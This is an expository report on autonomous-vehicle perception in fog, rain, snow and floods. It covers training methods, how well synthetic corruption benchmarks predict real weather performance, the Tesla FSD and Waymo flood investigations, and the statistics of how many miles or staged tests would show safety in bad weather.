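*WILD SAM* (Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha, 2026) presents a method intended to make false labels less harmful. When a labelled box contains few lidar points, the method rearranges them to follow the shape of a well-recorded object from the summer data. If the detector has mistaken a bush for a car, the points in the box then look like a car, so the network does not learn that bushes are cars. The method does not help with objects the detector missed.

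They compared this with LISA, a program that simulates rain and snow in lidar data. The detectors learned from labelled summer recordings and took their tests in real rain and snow. The table gives the mAP for cars, pedestrians and bicycles:

| Training data | PV-RCNN++ in rain | Voxel R-CNN in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Summer only | 21.4 | 24.3 |
| Simulated weather added | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| Pseudo-labelled real weather added | 25.4 | 30.3 |
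| Both added | 25.6 | 31.3 |

Khatounabadi and colleagues found that simulation alone worked best in snow but made the detector worse in rain, where nearly all of the gain came from real recordings. They could detect this harm only because they had labelled rain data to test on.

Most of the loss remained in both cases. The two detectors scored about 56 and 57 in summer, so the best result closed 12 percent of the gap in rain and 23 percent in snow. The adapted detectors also raised more false alarms. One that had adapted to rain scored 3.5 points lower on bicycles in snow than the original detector.

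Some of the gain may depend little on which weather the detectors adapted to. In detecting cars in rain, detectors that had adapted to snow improved more than those that had adapted to rain. Khatounabadi and colleagues suggest that the two conditions affect lidar in similar ways. The detectors may instead have simply benefited from more varied training data.

### Pretraining without labels

*Self-supervised pretraining* avoids wrong labels by training the network on a task that needs no labels. One common method makes two altered copies of an image, for example with different crops and colours, and trains the network to produce similar features for both. Engineers then use labelled data to train a detector on those features.

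DINOv3 is a network of this kind. In the tests described earlier, it helped with unfamiliar appearances but less in bad weather. Pretraining on a fleet's unlabelled fog recordings might help further, but a network that learns to produce the same features with and without fog may give a monitor less information about how thick the fog is.

### Adjusting the network while it drives

A car could also adapt its network to the weather it is in, which researchers call *test-time adaptation*. The simplest form changes how the network scales its features. Many networks subtract a typical value μ from each feature x and divide by its typical spread σ:

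y = (x − μ) / σ

μ and σ normally come from clear training images. If fog reduces all brightness differences to 30 percent of their original size, the features become too weak, but recalculating μ and σ from the last few foggy frames restores the features to their usual size. Real fog weakens distant objects more than near ones, however, so a single correction cannot suit both. The correction also amplifies noise.

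Another method changes the network so that its scores become more decisive. It reduces the *entropy*, which is highest for a score s of 0.5 and falls towards zero as s approaches 0 or 1:

H = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s)

The pedestrian in the earlier example had z = −1 in fog, which gave her a score of 0.27. The slope of H with respect to z is

dH/dz = −z · s(1 − s),

which is about +0.2 for her. Lowering the entropy therefore lowers z, and her score falls further below the threshold. The network becomes more certain of its mistake, and each further update can make this worse.

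Engineers can limit the damage by letting only a few of the network's values change and by restoring the original network at regular intervals. But a network that changes on the road is no longer exactly the one they tested.

### Do scores on artificial damage predict scores in real weather?

Synthetic data might still show which network is the most robust, even if it cannot replace real data in training. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested this for semantic segmentation, using networks trained on clear Cityscapes images. The researchers scored the networks on other Cityscapes images with the standard 15 kinds of artificial damage, at the middle level of severity, and on real fog, rain, snow and night scenes from ACDC. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores, where 1 means that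 the scores lie exactly on a rising line and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 kinds | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall correlation that artificial damage is a reliable substitute when comparing networks, so researchers need not photograph bad weather. Their results for fog and night are strong evidence against this. The squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in one score that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, is 58 percent overall and 75 percent for snow, but only 12 percent for fog and 7 percent for night. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so the name of an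 effect is a poor guide to what it measures. Some of the overall correlation may also arise because better networks do better on almost any image.

A high correlation would still not show how well a network performs in real weather. Suppose three networks score 60, 50 and 40 on artificial damage and 45, 35 and 25 in real weather. The correlation is exactly 1, but every real score is 15 points lower. The artificial scores are enough to choose the best of the three networks, but not to decide whether it is safe to use.

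The study tested only segmentation of camera images, and its 15 kinds of damage do not include rain or dirty lenses. The same group's larger benchmark, *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, repeats the claim that artificial damage can stand in for real conditions, but it tested its 61 object detectors only on artificial damage. Those detectors' scores collapsed in simulated fog, while YOLO11m's mAP stayed steady in real fog, but the images and the density of the fog differed. A score in simulated fog is weak evidence of performance in real fog unless someone has matched the two kinds of fog.

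### How much real labelled data is still needed

A small amount of real labelled data can help training considerably. In the ACDC tests, the first 100 labelled images raised a segmentation network's score by 9 points. Simulation and pseudo-labels mostly produced smaller gains, though these were measured on other tasks and scales. They are most useful for adding variety to a few hundred real examples, or for objects that rarely appear in recordings.

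Testing needs more, and the labels have to be real. If a detector has a recall r on n pedestrians, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly

2 · √(r(1 − r) / n)

A recall of 80 percent has a margin of error of 8 percentage points if the test contains 100 pedestrians, and 2.5 points if it contains 1,000. The dense-fog test that Hahner and colleagues used contained only 28 cyclists, so a recall of 50 percent would have a margin of about 19 points, and the test cannot show whether simulated fog improved the detection of cyclists.

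A developer needs about 12,000 labelled pedestrians to get a margin of error of 2.5 percentage points at each of three distance ranges in fog, rain, snow and darkness. These have to be separate encounters, not many frames of the same people. Other road users, sensor faults and combinations such as snow at night add to the total.

Generated clips cannot count towards this number, because the test has to reveal the generator's errors. The generator's training data must also exclude the real test recordings. Otherwise, the detector may be trained on generated copies of the test scenes.

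## What have failures on public roads shown?

Crashes and breakdowns on public roads happen in real weather and traffic, so they can expose failures that developers did not think to test for. Investigators can compare what a car's sensors recorded with what its software did, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. However, few such cases are well documented, and much of the evidence comes from the companies involved.

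### A white trailer and a foggy street

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S drove under the trailer of a lorry that was turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. The crash killed the Tesla's driver, who was using Autopilot, an early driver-assistance system. Tesla wrote afterwards that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the white side of the trailer against a brightly lit sky. The car also had radar, but Elon Musk said the radar ignored objects that looked like overhead road signs, to avoid needless braking.

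The NTSB's conclusions make the bright sky seem less important. Tesla had not designed the system to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, so a darker trailer might not have changed the outcome. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Tesla's design for letting drivers stop paying attention for long periods. NHTSA closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without identifying a defect. That does not contradict the NTSB's criticism, because a system can work as its maker intended and still be easy to misuse.

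In April 2023, several driverless Waymo cars failed in a different way, stopping in a San Francisco street and blocking traffic. Waymo blamed dense fog and promised software updates. By that account, the cars correctly stopped after detecting that visibility was too poor, but they obstructed the road because they did not pull over.

### Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance or automated driving. Four of these reports led the agency to open an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) on 17 October 2024. In each crash, according to NHTSA, a Tesla with FSD switched on had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another injured someone. The inquiry, PE24031, covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

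The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024, seven months later, and began developing an update to its degradation detection the next day. The timing suggests the report and the update are connected, but NHTSA does not say what prompted the update.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which allows more detailed technical work. It now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, including newer models, and nine crashes, including the original four. The toll is still one death and one injury. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

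In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, drivers either got no alert or got one immediately before impact, too late to help. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla told NHTSA that its updated degradation detection, if installed at the time, "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. An update can affect a crash without preventing it, for example by giving a warning too late. By Tesla's own analysis, the update would have made no difference to the other six. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

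The count of nine may also be too low. Tesla said that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during part of the period. A company that has not labelled its recordings consistently cannot be sure that a search will find every crash in fog. Searches for rare scenes in training data have a similar problem.

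The inquiry's focus has also narrowed. In 2024 NHTSA described the problem as a failure of the system's engineering controls to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. Since March 2026 the alleged defect has been a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver. Better warnings alone might therefore resolve the alleged defect, even if the cameras still could not detect a car ahead in glare.

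### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. One was for the internal messages, test records and safety assessments behind a document called "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in the degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but NHTSA has not described the document's contents, so it is weak evidence until more of it becomes public.

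NHTSA also requests measurements that would show how well the system works in bad conditions. These include the greatest distance at which FSD can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asks how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of its software for detecting poor visibility, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses each version produced. Engineers could use these figures to estimate a safe speed for each level of visibility, as in the stopping calculations above.

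In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA also asked for the studies and tests behind this decision. Drivers notice a silent alert only if they look at the screen, but proper supervision requires them to watch the road. Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, because drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often.

The same trade-off applies to braking. NHTSA asked how Tesla had reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility since April 2023, and whether this had led the system to miss more real hazards. On the day it sent the letter, NHTSA closed an earlier inquiry into needless braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

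### Tesla's position and the state of the inquiry

Tesla states on its website that drivers must actively supervise FSD and that it does not make the car autonomous. On this view, a driver who can see that the sun is blinding the cameras should take over without waiting for a warning, and the rules for a Level 2 system support that position.

But a driver cannot easily tell what the cameras can see. The sun can shine straight into a camera without dazzling the driver, and the car may keep steering smoothly until it fails to brake. Tesla's public statements have also encouraged confidence in the system in bad weather. When someone posted on X that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA quoted both posts and asked Tesla whether they were accurate and whether they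 implied more capability than the system has.

Tesla has also said publicly that direct photon counting, described earlier, eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. NHTSA asked for the tests behind this claim and for Tesla's assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash. A more recent update, FSD version 15, changed how cars control their speed in bad weather, according to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an AI-generated Chinese news item. The change helps only if the software recognises the fog. The item also mentions a few owners' good experiences, but these do not show how often the software does so.

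The inquiry was still open according to the item, dated 5 December 2026, and there appear to have been no reports of a recall or closure by then. Tesla's reply to the July letter was due on 12 August. NHTSA usually completes an engineering analysis within 18 months, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, so this one would end by about September 2027. An engineering analysis is the usual last step before a recall, but NHTSA can also close it without one. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla's approach, considers a recall likely. So far the agency has documented concerns about the system but has not determined that it is defective.

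### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek (Claims Journal, 2026). No one was hurt. In its report of the defect to NHTSA, Waymo wrote that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a flooded lane that might be impassable.

Waymo's safety board decided on a recall four days later. It covered 3,791 fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, all of which Waymo listed as having the defect. Waymo owns all the cars and had already applied the interim remedy described earlier, which limited where and when they drove, so the recall mainly made a formal record of an existing restriction.

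Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, so it is unclear why the car did not stop. Its designers may have wanted to avoid stopping on a fast road, where another driver might hit the car from behind. That would make this a failure of planning alone. It would be partly a failure of perception if the software was unable to estimate the water's depth, which is also possible. Cameras and lidar may detect the surface of a flood without measuring how deep it is, and a car that stopped for every large puddle would often block the road.

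The interim limits work only if someone can predict a flood. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Waymo blamed the speed of the storm and said the flooding began before the authorities issued a flash flood advisory, according to *waymo atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026), from the Atlanta newspaper AJC. An AJC journalist was riding in another Waymo car that got stuck three times, and a trip that normally took 20 minutes took two and a half hours.

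Waymo said in AJC's *waymo resumes robotaxi service in atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026) that only one car in Atlanta had to be recovered and "a handful" of others were delayed. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the company nevertheless stopped service in five cities and worked on further software updates for flooded roads.

Waymo still had no permanent remedy on 11 May, when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) and told the company to file an amended report once it had one. Waymo does not appear to have announced a permanent remedy by early December. Its software may have improved since May, but there is no public description of what its cars now do when they reach a flooded lane on a fast road.

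### The November storms in San Francisco

On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams. *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in The Machine Record's public register of robot incidents, reports that one car blocked traffic at a flooded junction and another was disabled on a different street. Waymo had tracked the storm beforehand and reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not pause the whole service until about 11 a.m.

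These incidents probably fall outside the April recall, which concerns only faster roads, and their consequences were milder. Press reports do not make clear whether each car stopped before the floodwater or stalled in it. A car that stalled had misjudged the flood. Stopping short of the water avoids that danger, though the car may block other traffic, including ambulances and fire engines. The register lists no regulator's document on the case.

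When the next storm approached, Waymo acted earlier, pausing its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on 23 November, before the worst weather arrived. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reported that the company cited forecasts of severe rain, exceptionally high tides and official safety advisories. The city's mayor had asked residents to avoid nonessential travel, so many human drivers would have stayed at home too.

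Pausing in advance is the safest of these responses, though it leaves passengers without a service. Operators of driverless fleets can do it more easily than carmakers. Waymo can take every car it owns off the road, while Tesla's customers decide for themselves whether to drive in fog.

### Where the chain broke in each case

Most of these cases involve more than one of the five places of failure described at the beginning:

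| Case | Conditions | Probable place of failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | White trailer, bright sky | Misreading: Tesla had not designed the system to identify crossing lorries | NTSB investigation |
| Tempe, 2018 | Night, street lighting | Misreading, then a wrong response | NTSB investigation |
| San Francisco, 2023 | Dense fog | Weakened signal, then a stop that blocked the road | Waymo's statement |
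| Tesla's nine crashes | Glare, fog, dust | Weakened signal and failure to register it in time | NHTSA inquiry, still open |
| San Antonio, April 2026 | Floodwater | Wrong response, perhaps with poor judgement of depth | Waymo's recall report |
| Atlanta and San Francisco, 2026 | Floodwater | Unclear | Press reports, Waymo's statements |

The Tesla and San Antonio crashes need different remedies. A better detector or an extra sensor might have helped the Teslas, whose software missed the danger or detected it too late. The Waymo car in San Antonio had already detected the water, so it needed a better rule for how to respond, and perhaps a way to judge the depth.

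None of these cases is a confirmed sensor fault, but that does not mean such faults are rare. Condensation inside a camera housing can look like fog in a recording, and it may have dried by the time anyone inspects the car. Electrek reports that Tesla's cameras can fog up without the software detecting it, but gives no figures. Glare and dirt can also act together, in which case an investigator who records only "sun glare" would miss the dirt's contribution.

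Poor visibility explains only some of these systems' failures. In November 2026 California temporarily banned Waymo's cars from motorways, partly because three had driven into an active construction zone and another had tried to pass police vehicles as they were forming a roadblock. ABC News does not mention bad weather in either incident.

### What crash reports cannot show

Nine crashes are enough to show that a failure happens and to study how it happens. They do not show how likely it is. For that, investigators would also need to know how far the cars had driven in the same conditions:

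crash rate in fog = crashes in fog / miles driven in fog

Crash reports alone can make the system with the higher crash rate look safer. Suppose one system has 9 crashes in 90 million miles of poor visibility, and another has 3 in 6 million. The first has three times as many crashes, but its rate is one per 10 million miles, compared with one per 2 million for the second.

NHTSA asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024, divided by vehicle model and by whether the car was using FSD, another assistance feature or neither. It did not ask for mileage by weather, so even a complete answer would not give a crash rate for fog or glare. Tesla might estimate the missing figure by counting the miles on which its own software detected poor visibility, but NHTSA suspects that this software often fails to detect it. If so, the estimate would leave out many of the miles driven in poor visibility.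 Comparing the cars' routes with weather records would work better for fog than for glare, which depends on the direction of the road and the height of the sun.

A fair comparison with human drivers also needs their crash rate in the same conditions. Fog makes driving more dangerous for everyone, so a high crash rate in fog does not by itself show that the automation is worse than a person. The comparison also has to account for when people use the system. If drivers switch FSD off in thick fog, its miles in fog will come mostly from thinner fog, and its crash rate will look better than if they had left it on.

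Crash reports for driver-assistance systems reflect the combined performance of the car and the driver. If drivers corrected 99 of every 100 failures before anything happened, nine crashes would correspond to about 900 failures, 891 of which would not appear in the reports. A Waymo car has nobody in the driver's seat to correct it, so a similar failure is more likely to result in a crash or a blocked street. Comparing the two companies' crash counts would therefore be misleading even if their cars had driven the same distance in the same weather.

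Crash counts also depend on how a crash is defined. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA counts a crash only if FSD was engaged at some point between 15 seconds before the crash and the end of the crash. This includes many crashes in which the driver took over at the last moment, but not those in which the driver took over earlier and struggled for more than 15 seconds to regain control. NHTSA also requires a physical impact with another road user or with property. A taxi that stops in fog and blocks an ambulance would not count, though it may do serious harm.

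Owners' complaints do not fill these gaps. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists none among the sources for the engineering analysis. This could be because the problem is rare or because drivers do not realise that glare has impaired the cameras. Someone who brakes in time for a car that FSD has missed may never learn that the system failed to detect it.

Outsiders see even less of the evidence than NHTSA does, because Tesla can ask the agency to keep parts of its answers confidential and publish only a redacted version. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes three further deaths in crashes where Tesla had reported one of the two systems as engaged, and questions how much the public can learn from redacted federal records. Without the details, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can check whether poor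 visibility contributed to these crashes.

Waymo's pauses create a similar gap. A fleet that stays off the road in every severe storm will have no storm crashes, so its crash record can't show whether its cars would have stopped before a flood or driven into it.

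## How much testing would show that perception is safe in bad weather?

A long record of driving in fog or snow without serious crashes would be the most direct evidence. But serious crashes are so rare, and dense fog so uncommon, that no developer could collect a long enough record before deploying a system. Developers therefore also need tests that stage dangerous situations.

### What a clean record proves

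Suppose a car has a crash rate of λ per mile, and crashes happen independently of one another. The probability of driving n miles without a crash is exp(−λn). The 95 percent upper limit on λ is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening by luck:

exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

A million miles without a crash rules out rates above about 3 per million miles, but the true rate could still be one crash every 350,000 miles. If one crash occurs in those million miles, the limit rises to about 4.7 per million, and the tester needs more than 1.5 times as many miles in total to rule out the same rates.

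In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a driverless fleet would have to drive to test its death rate. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so the fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. They concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

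The human rate has changed little since. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* puts it at 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the requirement slightly to 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 294 million. However, the rate for the first half of 2025 was lower than the full-year rate, so the full-year rate for 2026 may also be higher than 1.02.

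### How many miles fog would take

If 1 mile in 1,000 is in dense fog, a fleet has to drive 275 billion ordinary miles to collect 275 million foggy ones. That is about as far as everyone in the United States drives in a month. The 100-car fleet in RAND's estimate would need 12,500 years to drive that far.

Less severe events happen more often, so they need far fewer miles. The table applies the 3/n rule to several of them. The death rate is NHTSA's national figure for 2025, and the other human rates are the ones Waymo uses for city streets in the places where it operates:

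| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed | Total miles if 1 in 1,000 is foggy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million | 272 billion |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million | 14 billion |
| Crash in which an airbag inflates | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 1.9 billion |
| Crash with any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 0.8 billion |

A large taxi fleet could drive 800 million miles in a few years, but a low injury rate over that distance would not guarantee a low death rate. A car might avoid most minor collisions in fog by driving slowly in town, and still fail to detect a stopped lorry on a motorway.

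The human rates in the table cover all weather, but a fair comparison needs the rate in fog. Suppose people die five times as often per mile in fog as they do on average. A driverless fleet would then need only 55 million foggy miles without a death to show that it is no worse than human drivers in fog. Holding it to the all-weather rate would require it to be five times as safe as human drivers in the same fog. The actual rate in fog is hard to calculate because hardly anyone records how many miles people drive in it.

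The 3/n rule also assumes that the system stays the same and that the test miles are typical of later use. Developers update their software often, and miles driven with an old version count fully only if the new version is at least as good. A thousand miles in one fog bank provide less evidence than ten miles in each of a hundred fog banks.

### What the crash comparisons cover

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, about the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. They drove those miles as a working taxi service, so the record could not have served as evidence before deployment. It also doesn't establish the death rate, because Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

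The record is strong for less severe crashes. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers). It also reports 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The comparison covers city streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, but not motorways.

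An independent study found a smaller but still large difference. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), by IIHS, a research institute that US insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and kept only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. This left 64 crashes, 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its mileage, which companies do not have to report.

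Neither comparison gives separate results for fog or rain. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the peer-reviewed study behind Waymo's method, sorts crashes into 11 types, such as those at intersections or with cyclists, but none is based on weather. Waymo takes its human rates from the same counties and weights them towards the districts where its cars drive most, which accounts for local weather only indirectly. The five areas get almost no snow, so the results cannot show how the cars would perform in it.

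A low overall crash rate can hide a high crash rate in fog. Suppose people have 1 crash per million miles in clear weather and 3 in fog, while a driverless system has 0.2 in clear weather and 30 in fog. If 1 mile in 1,000 is foggy, the system has 77 percent fewer crashes per mile overall, even though in fog it crashes ten times as often as people do.

Breaking Waymo's results down by weather would show little about its safety in fog. If 1 mile in 1,000 were foggy, its cars would have driven about 271,000 miles in fog. People would have about one injury crash over that distance at their average rate, so Waymo's cars could have none without being safer. Rain is more promising. If it fell on 5 percent of the miles, people would have had about 51 injury crashes in it, enough for a useful comparison. But Waymo says the usual obstacle to more detailed comparisons is the data on human mileage. The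 traffic data it uses gives only annual averages, so it cannot adjust for the time of day, and the same problem would arise with rain.

Comparing cities is no substitute for measuring safety in bad weather. San Francisco is much foggier than Phoenix, yet Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers is larger in San Francisco, at 90 percent compared with 71 percent in Phoenix. This difference is mostly due to human drivers' much higher crash rate in San Francisco, since Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar. IIHS, which counted a wider range of crashes over an earlier period, found a smaller reduction in San Francisco (35 percent) than in Phoenix (76 percent).

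Waymo pauses service in severe storms, as it did in the Bay Area in November 2026. This favours Waymo in the comparison, because the human figures include storms, but the effect on the average is probably small. If people drive 0.5 percent of their miles in such storms and crash three times as often there, leaving out those miles would lower the human crash rate by only about 1 percent, too little to explain an 82 percent reduction.

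Waymo pauses its cars during storms, so it has no crash record from storms to compare, and its results apply only to the weather in which its cars drove. After the flood recall, Waymo told Transport Topics that it was "refining our extreme weather operations during periods of intense rain".

### Staging encounters instead of waiting for them

Most foggy miles are uneventful, so they reveal little about what happens when someone steps into the road. A developer can save a great many miles by splitting the crash rate into two parts:

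crashes per mile = dangerous encounters per mile × probability of failing in an encounter

Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of the car once every 20,000 foggy miles, and the developer wants to show that the car hits a pedestrian less than once every 20 million foggy miles. By the 3/n rule, showing this on the road would take 60 million foggy miles without a collision. But the target also means that the car may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters, and 3,000 staged encounters without a failure would show that. A test team could run those in a few months.

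The saving depends on measuring how often such encounters happen in fog and on making the staged ones as difficult as the real ones. If every test uses an adult in a pale coat who walks straight across, 3,000 successes don't show how the system would perform when a child in dark clothes runs out from behind a van.

Fog and rain chambers are best for measuring how far a sensor or detector can see. Engineers can set the visibility to 50 metres, place a dummy 25 metres ahead and repeat the run 60 times. If the detector finds the dummy every time, its failure rate in that setup is below about 5 percent. But most chambers are too short for a car to approach at motorway speed, and a brief run can miss slow effects. At the British test site, radar echoes weakened hour by hour as water collected on the sensor and targets.

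*Track tests* cover the whole car, including its brakes. AAA, the American motoring association, drove cars with driver assistance towards a stopped vehicle on a closed course in simulated moderate to heavy rain. The cars hit it in 17 percent of runs at 25 mph, according to Michigan Business Network's *Rained Out* (2021), and in 33 percent at 35 mph, according to DBusiness. DBusiness also reported that cars with lane-keeping assistance left their lane 69 percent of the time.

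Stopping from 35 mph takes about twice the braking distance as stopping from 25 mph, so the rise in collisions is consistent with rain delaying detection. The tests do not give a crash rate for rain, because a driver would normally brake before the emergency system had to. They are also weak evidence about the newest cars. AAA warned drivers not to rely too heavily on these systems in bad weather. In *Don't rely on safety systems in cars during bad weather* (Maile and Simmons, 2021), its engineering director, Greg Brannon, said that developers often test them in "somewhat perfect conditions".

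In tests that IIHS published in January 2025, three cars from the 2023 model year drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark. IIHS varied the street lighting and dressed the dummy in black, in a reflective jacket or in clothes with reflective strips. A Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84 percent of runs and a Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent, while a Subaru Forester avoided it in all but one. Reflective clothing, which makes a person easier for drivers to see, sometimes made the Honda and the Mazda respond worse, a weakness that a standard dummy might not have revealed. The Subaru's result shows that the technology of the time could do the task, so a test of one model cannot represent a whole type of system.

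Engineers can test how a car responds to sensor failure by causing faults deliberately. They can unplug a lidar, smear mud on a camera, turn the camera by 1 degree or delay its data by a tenth of a second, then measure how long the car takes to detect the fault and slow down. Ten faults at three levels of severity in four kinds of weather make 120 combinations, and 60 runs of each come to 7,200 runs. At five minutes a run, that takes 600 hours. The results apply only to the faults tested, and they do not show how often those faults occur on the road.

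*Replay* feeds stored sensor data to new software. It is the best way to compare two versions, because both process the same recording of fog. It can also show whether an update has made detection worse, which helps a developer decide how far miles driven with the old version still count as evidence. But the recording does not change when the new software would have braked earlier or taken another lane, so replay tests perception much better than it tests driving.

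A developer can also run *perception without control*, often called shadow mode, in which a person drives and the software detects objects without steering or braking. This collects data on each kind of weather in the proportion that drivers meet it, at little added risk. If a million customers' cars each drove 10,000 miles a year, and 1 mile in 1,000 were foggy, they would cover 10 million foggy miles a year.

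Such a fleet counts perception errors, since the software cannot cause a crash. Finding those errors requires other evidence of what was there, such as later frames or sudden braking by the driver. If the software misses a pedestrian and the driver passes safely, the data may contain no sign of the error. People also slow down in fog, so the recordings may not show the conditions the detector would have faced at the speed the software would have chosen.

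*Simulation* can cover far more encounters than any track, including ones too dangerous to stage. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such results apply to fog only if the simulation degrades the sensor data realistically. Developers can check this by repeating chamber and track runs in the simulator and comparing the distances at which the detector first finds the dummy in the real and simulated runs.

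### How Waymo plans to extend its service to snow

Waymo combines several of these methods for winter driving. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) sets out four steps.

Waymo's first step in preparing for snow is to learn how different winter conditions affect driving, from light dustings to whiteouts and icy patches. It collected data over tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, including upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. The second step is to extend the existing system instead of building a separate one for winter. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and changes the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Heating and automatic cleaning keep the sensors clear, and cars share information about road conditions with the rest of the fleet in the same city.

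In the third step, Waymo tests the system on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. On closed courses, engineers can make a car lose its grip on ice without endangering anyone. Simulation covers events too rare to wait for, such as the exceptional snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. In the last step, Waymo opens the service with rules about the local conditions in which its cars may operate.

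The order is sensible, and the final step lets Waymo limit its claim to the snow conditions it has tested. The mileage is enough to reveal common problems but far too small to establish a crash rate. If Waymo drove 50,000 miles without an injury crash, the upper limit on the injury crash rate would be 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human average in its cities. Nearly all the evidence of safety therefore has to come from the track and the simulator. Outsiders can judge the plan but not the result, because Waymo does not state how many tests the system must pass, what counts as a pass or how closely its simulated snow matches real snow.

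Limiting the conditions in which a car may operate reduces the testing a developer needs but does not eliminate it. A company that keeps its cars out of fog with visibility below 60 metres need not show that they can drive in it, but must still show that a car caught in such fog detects that visibility is below the limit and slows down or leaves the road safely. Testers therefore have to take the car into conditions worse than those in which it may operate.

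### How to build a test set

Much of the evidence about the detector itself comes from a test set of labelled recordings. The set needs about 12,000 pedestrians, and how engineers choose and score them matters as much as how many there are.

Recall should count at the distance where the car has to start reacting. Assuming that the car takes half a second to begin braking, these are its stopping distances:

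| Speed | Dry road (7 m/s²) | Wet road (4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 21 m | 31 m |
| 80 km/h | 46 m | 73 m |
| 110 km/h | 82 m | 132 m |

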